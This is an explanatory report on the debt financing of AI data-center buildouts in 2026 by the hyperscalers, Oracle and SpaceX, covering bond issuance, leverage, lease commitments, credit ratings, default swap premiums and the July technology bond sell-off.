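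$2.1 trillion spread evenly over five years is $420 billion a year. Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds was worth $7.6 trillion at the end of June, so AI borrowers would sell bonds equal to more than 5% of the index's value every year, though some of those bonds would be in other currencies or outside the index. JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad in 2026.

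Schrom's condition that the hyperscalers pay wider spreads to keep selling debt would do little to slow their borrowing, so bond buyers would have to do nearly all the adjusting. If technology spreads widened by 25 basis points, holders of the $767 billion of technology bonds in the index would lose about 1.75% at a duration of 7, or $13 billion. The hyperscalers would pay the extra 25 basis points only on new bonds. On $250 billion of borrowing, that would come to $625 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $900 billion of operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects them to generate in 2027.

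Long bonds are the hardest to sell. Jackson and Liu (2026) explain in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that demand for long corporate bonds is narrower in the United States than in Europe, which has large pension systems. Investors therefore ask for noticeably wider spreads on the hyperscalers' long bonds than on their short ones.

The US government competes for many of the same buyers. According to *Rear Window* (Cembalest, 2026), the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt in 2026 by the end of August, including debt of separate companies whose data center leases they backed. By Cembalest's calculation, the long-dated part carried as much interest-rate risk as $310 billion of ten-year bonds. That was half of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing for the year, and he thought it might be helping to push up Treasury yields. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing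 binge rattles US markets* (2026) describes the same pressure in October. If this is right, credit spreads, which measure only the extra yield over government bonds, understate the effect of AI borrowing on bond prices.

The best argument against these fears is that investors kept buying the bonds. Victoria Fernandez, a portfolio manager at Crossmark Global Investments, said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that appetite for the hyperscalers' bonds was high, but that she would start to worry if companies came back to the market over and over again. By then, Alphabet had sold bonds in six currencies since February. Jackson and Liu expected "some indigestion" but no credit crisis, and the evidence on supply doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

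### How far had leverage risen?

According to an alarming statistic that circulated widely that summer, the hyperscalers' gross leverage had doubled in about six months, from 0.9 to 1.8 times, and was now higher than the energy sector's. Awesome Capital's *Days After Record IPO, SpaceX To Sell $20 Billion In Bonds* (2026), a blog post, credits the calculation to Morgan Stanley and dates the lower figure to the third quarter of 2025. Montgomery Investment Management's *Watching Hyperscaler debt* repeats the numbers without naming Morgan Stanley, and neither source defines gross leverage.

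Gross leverage normally means total debt, without subtracting cash, divided by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). The 1.8 figure is hard to reproduce using that definition. FactSet (2026) put the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion in July, so a ratio of 1.8 would require combined EBITDA of about $390 billion. But their operating cash flow in 2025 was already $603 billion, even after interest and tax.

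Oracle could explain the level. S&P at one point forecast leverage of 4.8 for Oracle's current financial year, counting some commitments as debt, according to PPC Land. If the other four companies had leverage of 1.0, the simple average would be 1.76. But this would not explain the doubling, because Oracle was already deep in debt the previous autumn. Morgan Stanley may have counted leases as well. Without the definition, the figure is useful only as a sign that leverage was rising.

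FactSet calculates that the annual increase in the five companies' debt equalled 9% of their capital spending in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026.

Debt was still low relative to earnings. Total debt was around one year's EBITDA or less at every hyperscaler except Oracle. For comparison, Eufinger and Sakasai, in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, sorted American public companies into three groups of industries by exposure to AI and found median debt-to-EBITDA ratios between 2.85 and 3.91. Even the disputed ratio of 1.8 would be well below those medians.

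The strongest companies also had enough cash to repay all their debt at once. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $453 billion of cash and $364 billion of debt, according to figures from the research firm CreditSights that GlobalCapital published in July. Oracle had $32 billion of cash and $130 billion of debt. According to FactSet, the four stronger companies would usually face a downgrade if their net debt reached 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA, and all four were well below that level.

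Lenders who worried about leverage were mostly thinking about the end of the decade. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that 2028 will be the turning point, when AI revenue accelerates and capital spending grows more slowly. Before Oracle's July downgrade, S&P expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow to begin recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to a summary of its report in The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. By late August, it expected no recovery until 2029, although the group by then included SpaceX.

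Lenders to telephone companies in the late 1990s faced a similar problem. The bond manager PIMCO points out that internet traffic grew after the fiber-optic boom, but much more slowly than the companies had planned for, and many of the investments lost their value. Equipment makers had also lent to their customers, which made demand look stronger than it was. PIMCO sees some of the same circular financing in AI, where suppliers help finance their customers.

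It nonetheless concludes that today's best hyperscalers look far stronger than the telephone companies did at a comparable stage. The hyperscalers' capital spending is growing faster relative to their assets, but takes up a smaller share of operating cash flow. Demand was also growing quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 37% at Amazon's cloud business, 43% at Microsoft's and 82% at Google's, according to Cembalest. A lender to Alphabet could misjudge the timing of AI's growth by several years and still expect repayment.

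### SpaceX had less room for error

Lenders to SpaceX had less room for error in the forecasts. The company's free cash flow was −$5.4 billion in 2024 and −$14.1 billion in 2025, and an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated −$28 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). If that estimate is about right, SpaceX would use most of the $113 billion that S&P expected it to use by the end of 2027 in that final year.

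The table compares S&P's projections with the cash SpaceX held after its listing. The second row subtracts the $20 billion bridge loan that the company repaid with proceeds from its $25 billion bond sale.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash after the listing | $100.8bn |
| Bond sale, less repayment of the bridge loan | +$5bn |
| Expected cash use to the end of 2027 | −$113bn |
| Expected cash use in 2028 | −$90bn |
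| **Shortfall at the end of 2028** | **−$97bn** |
| Cash the company wants to keep in reserve | $25bn |
| **New money needed by the end of 2028** | **about $122bn** |

S&P expected SpaceX to borrow most of the money it needed. It forecast that the company would have $132 billion of debt in 2028, up from close to zero after adjusting for cash and leases, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). S&P did not expect SpaceX to have positive cash flow until 2030.

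The rating agencies still gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings. S&P rated it BBB (GlobalCapital's report of BBB+ appears to be a mistake), and Moody's rated it one notch higher, at Baa1. Moody's had given Nvidia the same rating almost a decade earlier, when Nvidia had been public for 16 years and had more than $1 billion of free cash flow. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, thought the agencies were giving SpaceX a lot of credit for things that had not happened yet.

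The rating agencies regarded SpaceX's cash burn as a choice to invest in growth rather than a weakness in the business, according to Asianet Newsable. SpaceX leads the launch industry, its Starlink satellite network brings in billions of dollars of recurring revenue, and it had no plans to pay dividends or buy back shares. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson said much of the near-term spending would earn returns quickly. He thought SpaceX could win rating upgrades and come to resemble a hyperscaler if Elon Musk achieved 75% of his aims.

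Fitch expected growing earnings to keep SpaceX's leverage within or below the company's target of two to three times EBITDA. Based on S&P's figure of $132 billion for its debt, SpaceX would need at least $44 billion of EBITDA in 2028 to keep leverage at or below three times, though the two agencies may count debt differently.

SpaceX could also raise the whole $122 billion by selling new shares. With a market value of around $2 trillion, it would need to sell stock worth about 6% of the company. This is the best argument for lending to it, but it depends on the share price staying high, and SpaceX had already lost more than $600 billion of market value before the bond sale. If investors lost faith in its AI business, the company would find it harder to sell shares just as it needed the money. It could instead cut its spending, which the agencies called "elective," but any data centers it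 left unfinished would earn nothing.

### Long loans for equipment that wears out

SpaceX and Nvidia sold 30-year bonds in June, and Alphabet had sold a 100-year bond in February. Much of what AI companies buy will be obsolete long before such bonds fall due. According to FactSet, chips and servers make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' data center spending in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, and the companies assume this equipment lasts five or six years.

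Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for 30 years and spends $6 billion of it on data center equipment that lasts six years. To keep the data center running until the bond matures, the company has to replace the equipment four times, which costs another $24 billion at constant prices. The bond paid for only the first set, so whether lenders get their money back depends on how well the company keeps investing, even after the managers who sold the bond have retired.

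A mortgage lender usually avoids this problem by having the borrower repay part of the loan each year, so the debt shrinks as the house ages. A company that issues an ordinary bond, by contrast, repays all the principal at maturity.

Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that the equipment will last only three or four years. FactSet estimates that the companies will spend about $380 billion on it in 2026. Depreciation on that spending would be $63 billion a year if the equipment lasted six years and $127 billion a year if it lasted three. The usual measure of leverage, debt divided by EBITDA, would be the same in either case because EBITDA excludes depreciation. By that measure, a company that has to keep replacing its equipment looks as safe as one with the same debt and EBITDA whose buildings last for 40 years.

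So far the evidence favors the longer estimate. Rental rates and resale prices have held up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which are three to six years old. But FactSet attributes this partly to the shortage of computing capacity. In the glut that lenders fear, old chips would probably lose their value first.

Investors were also reportedly uneasy about very long bonds partly because technology companies have lost their lead before. Motorola, the last technology company before Alphabet to sell a 100-year bond, later fell behind in mobile phones, and Google bought its phone business in 2012.

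Some investors doubted that long bonds paid enough for the risk. Kevin SigRist, chief investment officer of North Carolina's pension system, liked the hyperscalers' balance sheets and yields of nearly 5%. But he told Fortune (2026) in March that spreads were "very, very tight" and that longer bonds offered little extra yield. His fund held less of the sector than the index did.

A rough calculation suggests that Alphabet's long bonds paid investors generously for default risk. Its 40-year dollar bonds had a spread of 95 basis points in February. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that spread covers the expected loss from a default risk of about 1.6% a year (0.95 ÷ 0.6), or about 47% over the 40 years to 2066. An investor who thought default was less likely than that was being paid more than the expected loss.

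SigRist's complaint makes more sense for an investor who may have to sell early. If a longer bond yields hardly any more than a shorter one, its owner gets almost nothing for taking the extra price risk. Obsolescence could hurt such an investor even without a default, because nervous buyers would offer less for the bond.

Alphabet can also repay its bonds with income from search advertising, which gives lenders some protection if a particular generation of chips turns out to be a bad investment. The life of the equipment matters more when the rest of the business is weaker, so it is a more serious worry for Oracle's lenders than for Alphabet's.

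### The same bet in stocks and bonds

Pension funds and households hold bonds partly to protect themselves when shares fall. That protection is weaker if the same companies dominate both markets. Before the borrowing boom, the five hyperscalers made up close to 20% of global stock market value but only about 3.5% of public investment-grade debt, according to Neuberger Berman.

Technology's share of investment-grade bonds grew from below 2% in 2005 to about 10% by the middle of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures reported by the Miami Herald. Only banks had a larger share, at around 22%.

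Donahue and colleagues calculated that three more years of technology bond sales at $250 billion a year would double the sector's size and raise its share of the index to a high-teens percentage. Eufinger and Sakasai projected a share of about 17% within two years. Jackson and Liu expected the five hyperscalers alone to approach 10% by 2030.

Bond indexes make the problem worse because they weight companies by how much they owe, while stock indexes weight them by market value. A fund that follows a bond index therefore lends the most to the companies with the most debt.

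Bloomberg's main US corporate index also omits some of the exposure. Jackson and Liu note that data center developers increasingly sell bonds only to large institutions, in a form the index excludes. Different companies' bonds can also depend on the same customers. FactSet reports that dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is evident across the hyperscalers. An investor who sells Oracle's bonds to buy Microsoft's is lending to a much stronger borrower but still carries some of the same risk.

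Suppose a pension fund has 60% of its money in global shares and 40% in US corporate bonds, and the hyperscalers make up 20% of the shares and 10% of the bonds. If AI disappoints, the hyperscalers' shares might fall by 40% and the spreads on their bonds widen by one percentage point. At a duration of 7, those bonds would lose 7%. The fund would lose 4.8% of its total value on the hyperscalers' shares and less than 0.3% on their bonds.

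Even in a bad case, then, nearly all the losses come from shares the fund already owned. Damien Hill, who co-manages a bond fund at BNY, similarly said in *Do bond markets have an AI spending problem?* (Hawker, 2026) that the bond market was nowhere near as concentrated as the stock market. He thought it could become so if the hyperscalers kept borrowing at the same rate, and that many investors would dislike that. Richard Jones of Insight Investment suggested holding bonds issued by utilities, which he considered well insulated from AI spending.

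Concentration is therefore a weak reason to expect large losses but a better reason to expect wider spreads, because a fund that already holds a lot of Alphabet shares may want a discount before it also buys Alphabet's bonds.

### What the companies owe outside their reported debt

The hyperscalers had also committed to large payments that did not appear as debt. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) put the five companies' future lease payments at $969 billion at the end of 2025. Leases that had not yet begun accounted for $662 billion, more than all the debt Moody's already attributed to the companies. A lease generally goes on the balance sheet only when it starts, and many of the leased data centers were still under construction.

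Later estimates are higher, partly because the companies signed more leases and partly because the estimates count different things. The last two rows of the table come from Ma (2026), *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*.

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February 2026 | Leases not yet begun | $662bn |
| PIMCO | Spring 2026 | Leases not yet begun | $822bn |
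| Moody's | July 2026 | Off-balance-sheet deals, mostly data centers under construction | $1.2tn |
| Nikkei | July 2026 | Leases and long-term purchases of chips and servers | $1.65tn |

Nikkei's total had grown eightfold in four years and exceeded the $1.35 trillion of debt that the companies did report.

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a large commitment can stay off the balance sheet. A joint venture owns the site, and Meta will rent it from 2029. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion in rent for the first four years and can renew the lease for up to 20 years in total. Because four years is a short lease for a landlord that has just built a specialized data center, Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if Meta leaves and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and declines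 over time.

If Meta left after four years, when the agreed amount had fallen to $25 billion and the property was worth only $15 billion, it would owe the $10 billion difference. The data center is most likely to lose value if the whole industry has built too much, and Meta's other AI investments would probably be doing badly then too.

Two accounting rules kept the later rent and the guarantee off Meta's balance sheet. A company counts rent from a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. It records a payment under the guarantee only if the payment is probable, which requires the lease to end first. If Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing, it records neither, because renewal is not certain enough and leaving is not probable. Yet it will either keep paying rent or risk having to pay under the guarantee.

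Moody's and S&P disagreed over how to treat the data center leases, IFR reported. Moody's said it might add to its figure for a company's debt if the accounts understated the cash the company would probably have to pay. S&P also counts some debt-like obligations and assesses each guarantee separately. An agency's decision could therefore change a company's rating even if the company borrowed no more.

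There are fair reasons to worry less about the larger totals. The companies disclose most of these commitments in the notes to their accounts, so a careful lender can find them. The lease totals add up payments due over many years without discounting them, so they exceed what those payments are worth today. If Meta had built Hyperion itself, it would probably have borrowed the money, so the lease replaces other debt as well as adding to its obligations. In July, Moody's said the hyperscalers still had some of the strongest balance sheets of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk.

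But a company can cancel a data center it planned to build much more easily than it can escape a lease it has signed. It also can't sell a leased building or pledge it as collateral. BIS adds that the joint ventures borrow from private credit funds and insurers, with further support from banks, so a call on a guarantee or trouble refinancing a venture could spread to other lenders.

#### Testing the debt with three models

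In September, the research arm of the insurer Allianz tried to estimate how much these commitments should affect credit spreads. Its paper, *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, covers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. It applies Merton's model and two related models, CreditGrades and one based on the KMV method.

Allianz found the market's calm mostly justified when counting only the debt on the balance sheet. Leverage ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%, which must be debt relative to the companies' market value, not their earnings. The models' results broadly matched market prices and credit ratings for most of the group. Meta, Oracle and SpaceX looked weaker than their ratings, Meta because of its debt and the other two because their share prices were so volatile.

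Adding the off-balance-sheet commitments raised the debt burden by almost 150% on average and lowered the models' assessment of credit quality by one to two "notches". In Allianz's examples, Microsoft fell from Aaa to A and Meta fell from Baa to Ba, which is junk. Allianz is evidently using "notch" to mean a whole letter grade, while the rating agencies use it for a smaller step, such as Aa1 to Aa2.

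That result for Meta deserves some scepticism. Moody's rated the company Aa3 in February, while the model rated it Baa, several notches lower, even without the extra commitments. Cembalest calculated in September that Meta's debt, including that of its special vehicles, was only 0.45 times its EBITDA. The model relies heavily on share prices, which can fall because investors expect lower profits, even when a company has plenty of cash to pay its lenders.

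A very strong borrower can also lose several grades in these models while its spread hardly moves. The models measure safety by the distance to default, which is roughly how many standard deviations the company's value would have to fall before it could no longer cover its debts. Under a normal distribution, a company that drops from six standard deviations to four still has only about a 0.003% chance of default, while the same drop from three to one raises the chance from 0.1% to 16%.

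Allianz found that recognizing the leases would add only about 10 basis points to the average model spread, with large differences between companies. A severe shock, with share prices down 10%, their volatility up 10 percentage points and debt up by half, would add about 20 basis points. Volatility was especially important. The companies looked vulnerable in the models even with data from mid-2022, when they owed far less.

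Allianz concluded that investors had recognized that the risk was rising but had underestimated its size. The average premium on the eight companies' credit default swaps had slightly more than doubled in a year, from about 22 to 50 basis points, while including the extra commitments in the models raised the average spread sixfold.

In basis points, however, investors had already asked for more extra compensation than the models could justify, even in the severe scenario. If the leases add about 10 basis points and that is a sixfold increase, the model spread rose from roughly 2 basis points to 12, while the market premium rose by 28 basis points. Comparing the multiples is misleading because basis points determine what a lender earns or loses.

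## July 2026: higher spending plans and a wider sell-off in technology bonds

S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, on July 9. MUFG (2026) calls the cut unexpected. S&P had several reasons for it. Oracle planned $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending in its new financial year, well above the $60 billion S&P had assumed, according to BondbloX. Cloud infrastructure, the business of renting out computing capacity, brought in 27% of Oracle's revenue in the year to May. S&P expected that share to reach almost 60% two years later and considered the business riskier than selling software and databases, PPC Land reported. One customer also accounted for roughly half of Oracle's contracted revenue, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

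Oracle already owed about 4.3 times its EBITDA, and it had signed roughly $260 billion of data center leases, as Euronext (2026) reported.

### Why the last step above junk matters

A one-step cut in a credit rating usually costs lenders little. Oracle's next cut, from BBB- to junk, could cost them much more, because many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If that happened, some of them would have to sell Oracle's bonds and others would stop buying. Funds that specialize in junk bonds have far less money to invest, so the price might have to fall a long way to attract them, even if Oracle's chance of default had barely changed. Investors who expect this have a reason to sell early. Yields on Oracle's ten-year bonds were already closer to those of junk bonds than investment-grade ones, according to The Next Web.

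One more cut by S&P would not set off all of this selling. Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle two steps above junk, and Bloomberg's bond index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in the index until a second agency rated it junk. But a fund whose rules go by the lowest rating would have to act on S&P's decision alone. S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, which means it did not expect to change the rating soon.

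S&P also lowered its rating on Oracle's commercial paper (IOUs that companies sell to borrow for a few weeks or months) from A-2 to A-3, a grade that few money market funds will buy. Ratings matter to some of Oracle's suppliers too. A few weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

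### Amazon pays more to borrow

Bond buyers also demanded more from Amazon, a much stronger company. In early July, it sold $25 billion of bonds, which Ma describes as a surprise to the market. Orders came to 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March. (The March ratio of 2.9 in the earlier table includes the euro bonds, which probably explains the difference.) On its longest bonds, Amazon paid a new-issue concession of 18 to 21 basis points, well above the average of about 12 for hyperscalers. A 40-year bond with a yield near 6% has a duration of about 15, so if the yields on Amazon's older 40-year bonds rose by 20 basis points to match, their holders would lose 3%.

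"Investors are pushing back," Bank of America wrote. Torsten Slok's figures show that orders for hyperscaler bonds as a group fell more steeply, from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point over the same months, so buyers had not lost interest in corporate bonds generally. Slok's July figure is lower than Amazon's 2.5, perhaps because he counted the orders that remained after final pricing.

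The fall in orders from five times the amount on offer to two probably exaggerates how much demand weakened. A fund that wants $20 million of a new bond orders $100 million if it expects to receive a fifth of what it asks for, but only $40 million if it expects to receive half. When every fund does this, total orders fall by that much although each fund wants as many bonds as before. The larger concession is better evidence of reluctance, because Amazon had to pay it.

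JPMorgan's strategists attributed the wider spreads to investors trying to price in faster borrowing. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans worldwide in 2026 by late July, compared with its estimate of $322 billion for all of 2025, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. Ma reports forecasts of $300 billion a year of bonds from the top five hyperscalers. JPMorgan expected SpaceX to raise another $375 billion of debt between 2026 and 2030, or $75 billion a year.

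### A cheaper model from China

On Friday, July 17, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an AI model that anyone would be able to download and run. According to company results reported in The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026), it outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Tolomia (2026) noted in *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* that it also cost less to use than the best American models.

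The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 1.4% that day, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Chip stocks fell the most, and Apple overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* attributes the fall to Kimi K3 as well as weak results from Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC, the war with Iran and fear of higher interest rates.

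A cheap model matters to lenders because AI developers pay for much of the computing capacity that the hyperscalers borrow to build. Suppose a developer collects $10 billion a year from its users and spends $6 billion on renting computers. A cheaper rival forces it to halve its prices. If usage then doubles, revenue returns to $10 billion, but the computing bill doubles to $12 billion at the same rent. The developer has to make its model cheaper to run, negotiate a lower rent, find new investors or cut back. A company that borrowed to build the data center may then collect less rent than it planned but owe the same interest.

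Oracle was especially exposed because it was counting on OpenAI for $300 billion over five years. Axios linked a record price for Oracle default swaps to traders working out what cheap Chinese models would do to profits from supplying computing capacity.

There are good reasons the damage might be limited. Kimi K3 was free to download, but running it takes chips and electricity. Lower prices could also bring in customers who found AI too expensive. Cloud companies can earn money from several developers' models, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on July 22 that Google would offer other companies' models alongside its own.

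The news was also less bad for bondholders than for shareholders. Ma points out that American companies might respond to lower revenue by cutting capital spending. This would hurt Nvidia's sales, but Alphabet and Amazon would need to borrow less, which could suit lenders who worried more about a surge of new bonds than about default. Oracle's lenders had less to gain because the company had already signed its leases.

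### Alphabet raises its spending plan again

On July 22, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, from the $180 billion to $190 billion it had planned when it sold shares in June. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi announced the new range on a call with analysts and repeated that spending would increase significantly in 2027, according to a transcript published by AllMind.

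Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) noted that free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure since Google's stock listing in 2004. The amounts below come from Alphabet's quarterly report (2026). The last column shows the new spending forecast minus first-half spending, divided equally between the two remaining quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Average quarter in the second half, if the forecast holds |
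|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $45.8bn | $39.1bn | – |
| Capital spending | $35.7bn | $44.9bn | $57bn–$62bn |
| Free cash flow | $10.1bn | −$5.9bn | – |

Alphabet was still very profitable. Operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, to $40.8 billion. Operating cash flow rose about 40%, even though Alphabet had spent money building AI computer systems for later delivery to customers. Ashkenazi said this build-up of inventory was affecting cash flow. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $53.3 billion.

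The quarter's net income of $112 billion is much less useful for judging Alphabet's ability to repay debt. It includes $99 billion of pre-tax gains on investments, mainly from a rise in the value of Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and a private company. Alphabet had not sold those stakes, so the gains had brought in no cash.

If Alphabet's quarterly operating cash flow in the second half matched the average of the previous four quarters, about $46 billion, its spending would exceed its cash flow by $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter, or $22 billion to $32 billion over the half-year. The June share sale had already raised more than that, $49.6 billion after costs.

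But not all of that money was still protecting lenders. Alphabet reported $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, of which $87.1 billion was shares in other companies. Those shares, which probably include the SpaceX stake, could lose value just when AI was doing badly. Without them, Alphabet's cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by about $57 billion, only around $11 billion more than at the end of March, though the March figure may include some shares too. Negative free cash flow and ordinary dividends together used less than $9 billion during the quarter, so most of the missing money must have gone elsewhere, probably in part to employees' taxes and investments in other companies.

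#### What Murphy had expected

Tom Murphy had taken the June share sales as a sign that capital spending would probably keep rising. Within weeks, Alphabet did raise the midpoint of its planned capital spending range, by $15 billion.

Most stock analysts had not expected this. Before the results, their average forecast for 2026 was $187.1 billion according to Axios and $187.8 billion according to S&P Global (2026), only $2 billion to $3 billion above the middle of the old range. If they drew the same conclusion from the share sale as Murphy did, they must have expected the extra spending to come after 2026.

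Ashkenazi's explanation only partly fits Murphy's argument. She said the forecast had risen mainly because computing capacity was arriving sooner than planned, so some of the $15 billion may be spending brought forward from 2027. The company's contracts are stronger evidence that spending would stay high. At the end of June, Alphabet had $811 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, more than four times its annual operating cash flow. Most were for data center equipment and inventory, and about $201 billion of the total was short-term. It had also signed leases with $85.2 billion of payments that had not yet begun, up from $58.5 billion six months earlier.

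Anthony Woodside's view that more debt would follow the share sale also gained support. Ashkenazi said Alphabet had no plans to sell more equity beyond the at-the-market program for employees' taxes. Alphabet would therefore have to borrow for any shortfall that its cash in hand did not cover. It sold bonds again in August.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 2% in late trading after the results, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

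### Default swaps, company by company

The table shows MUFG's figures for the cost of five-year default swaps on July 17, with the hyperscalers identified by their S&P ratings. The last column gives the implied chance of default, assuming that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar and that the premium pays only for expected losses. The second assumption makes these figures higher than the true chances of default.

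| Borrower | S&P rating | Premium (basis points a year) | Chance of default within five years, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 48 | 4% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 57 | 5% |
| Amazon | AA | 57 | 5% |
| Meta | AA- | 76 | 6% |
| SpaceX | BBB or BBB+ (reports differ) | 158 | 12% |
| Oracle | BBB- | 189 | 15% |
| *Investment-grade index* | *A- on average* | *51* | *4%* |
| *Junk index* | *below BBB-* | *306* | *23%* |

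Alphabet's rating is five steps above the average for investment-grade companies, yet insuring its debt cost slightly more than average. The hedging against AI lending that MUFG reports is a better explanation than fear of default, since probably few investors thought Alphabet more likely to default than the average investment-grade company.

A year earlier, Oracle's premium had been only 4 basis points higher than Alphabet's, according to GlobalCapital. Alphabet's had since risen by 23 basis points. Soon after the date of the table, Oracle's rose another 23 basis points to 212.

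### Where bonds lost most

SpaceX's bonds had the clearest losses. By July 17, less than four weeks after the sale, spreads had widened at every maturity, by 32 basis points on the five-year bonds, 52 on the ten-year bonds and 63 on the 30-year bonds, according to MUFG. Spreads on the 20-year bonds widened most, by 69 basis points.

By July 21, GlobalCapital's prices showed that the five-year bonds had fallen from $99.92 to $97.71 per $100, and the 30-year bonds from $99.45 to $89.73. The prices imply that buyers had lost about $1.2 billion across all five parts of the sale, or nearly 5% of the $25 billion they lent. Wider spreads caused about $940 million of the loss, or roughly three-quarters, based on MUFG's figures for the change in spread multiplied by each bond's duration. Higher Treasury yields caused most of the rest. The split is approximate because the two sets of figures are four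 days apart.

Amazon's new bonds were a much better investment. The 30- and 40-year bonds lost about two percentage points with minimal spread widening, according to GlobalCapital. At a duration of about 15, a rise of 13 basis points in Treasury yields would cause that loss. Buyers had insisted on a generous concession when the bonds were sold, which may be why spreads widened so little afterwards.

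The average spread on technology companies' investment-grade dollar bonds rose from 79 basis points in late June to 83 on July 17. At a duration of 7, that increase lowers prices by about 0.3%. The change in older bonds may have been even smaller, because SpaceX's bonds, which had an average spread of about 183 basis points by then, would have raised the average by around 3 if the index had added them. However, the index may not have included them, because SpaceX sold them privately to institutions.

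Technology bonds in euros and sterling mostly moved with their own markets, according to MUFG. If Alphabet defaulted, it would presumably default on its bonds in every currency, so a problem confined to dollar bonds suggests that investors were reacting more to the volume of dollar borrowing than to the risk of default. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the European indices contain a different mix of technology companies, and MUFG warns that the sterling index covers only a few bonds.

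### Stocks and bonds begin to move together

According to MSCI, Alphabet's and Tesla's results set off a broader fall in technology stocks on July 23, and Meta's had a similar effect on July 29. MSCI reported on July 30 that the credit market had reacted much less. Oracle was the exception, and its spreads had already been higher than the others'.

MSCI also dated the unusually close link between share prices and credit spreads to July 21. The link held for every company in the group except Apple, which was not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

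The two findings are compatible, because a correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far they move. Suppose a company's shares fall 5% on Monday, 2% on Tuesday and 4% on Wednesday, while the spread on its bonds widens by 1, 0.4 and 0.8 basis points on those days. The correlation is a perfect −1. The shares have lost more than 10% of their value, but a bond with a duration of 7 has lost only about 0.15%.

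MSCI's second finding also covers only eight trading days, during which the same news about AI spending affected most of the companies. A few large shocks can produce a strong correlation that disappears when the news changes. If the correlation lasts, hyperscaler bonds will give less protection to an investor who also owns the shares.

### Strong finances, changing balance sheets

Analysts at Moody's wrote in July that most of the big technology companies still had very strong credit metrics, Axios reported. But the analysts also saw a "material shift in the structure of their balance sheets" as spending led to heavy borrowing.

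Alphabet's debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year, and its quarterly interest expense from $261 million to $1.28 billion. The ratio of operating income to interest expense fell from 120 in the second quarter of 2025 to 32 a year later. Operating income could fall by another 90% and still cover the interest three times over, so Moody's had no reason to sound alarmed. But investors who had bought Alphabet's bonds when it hardly borrowed were now lending to a company with much more debt.

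### Was there a sell-off in technology bonds?

The Next Web later wrote that Alphabet's higher spending plan had helped trigger a July sell-off in technology bonds, which seems to conflict with MSCI's account of a muted response. The accounts differ partly because they cover different companies. MSCI's group includes Apple but leaves out SpaceX, whose bonds lost more than any of the others with published prices. The Next Web's examples of weak demand are SpaceX's bonds and a financing deal for a Meta data center, and neither is an ordinary bond from one of the strongest hyperscalers.

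Prices also fell further than spreads alone would suggest, because Treasury yields were rising. A fund that owned Amazon's 40-year bonds lost money in July, even though MSCI would have recorded hardly any change in Amazon's credit.

The timing makes Alphabet's part in the sell-off hard to judge. Its forecast can't have caused the losses on SpaceX's bonds, which had already reached $1.2 billion by the day before Alphabet's results, or the large concession Amazon had paid about two weeks earlier. The forecast may have pushed spreads wider in the last week of July, but MSCI's evidence suggests the effect was small for every hyperscaler except Oracle.

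## August to December 2026: lenders keep lending at a higher price

On Thursday, August 6, two weeks after raising its spending plan, Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in ten parts, with maturities from two to 40 years. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, and only Oracle and Amazon had drawn more in 2026, The Next Web reported. Alphabet still had to pay more than it had six months earlier. Its banks first marketed the 40-year bonds at 155 basis points over Treasuries and settled at 130, compared with 95 in February.

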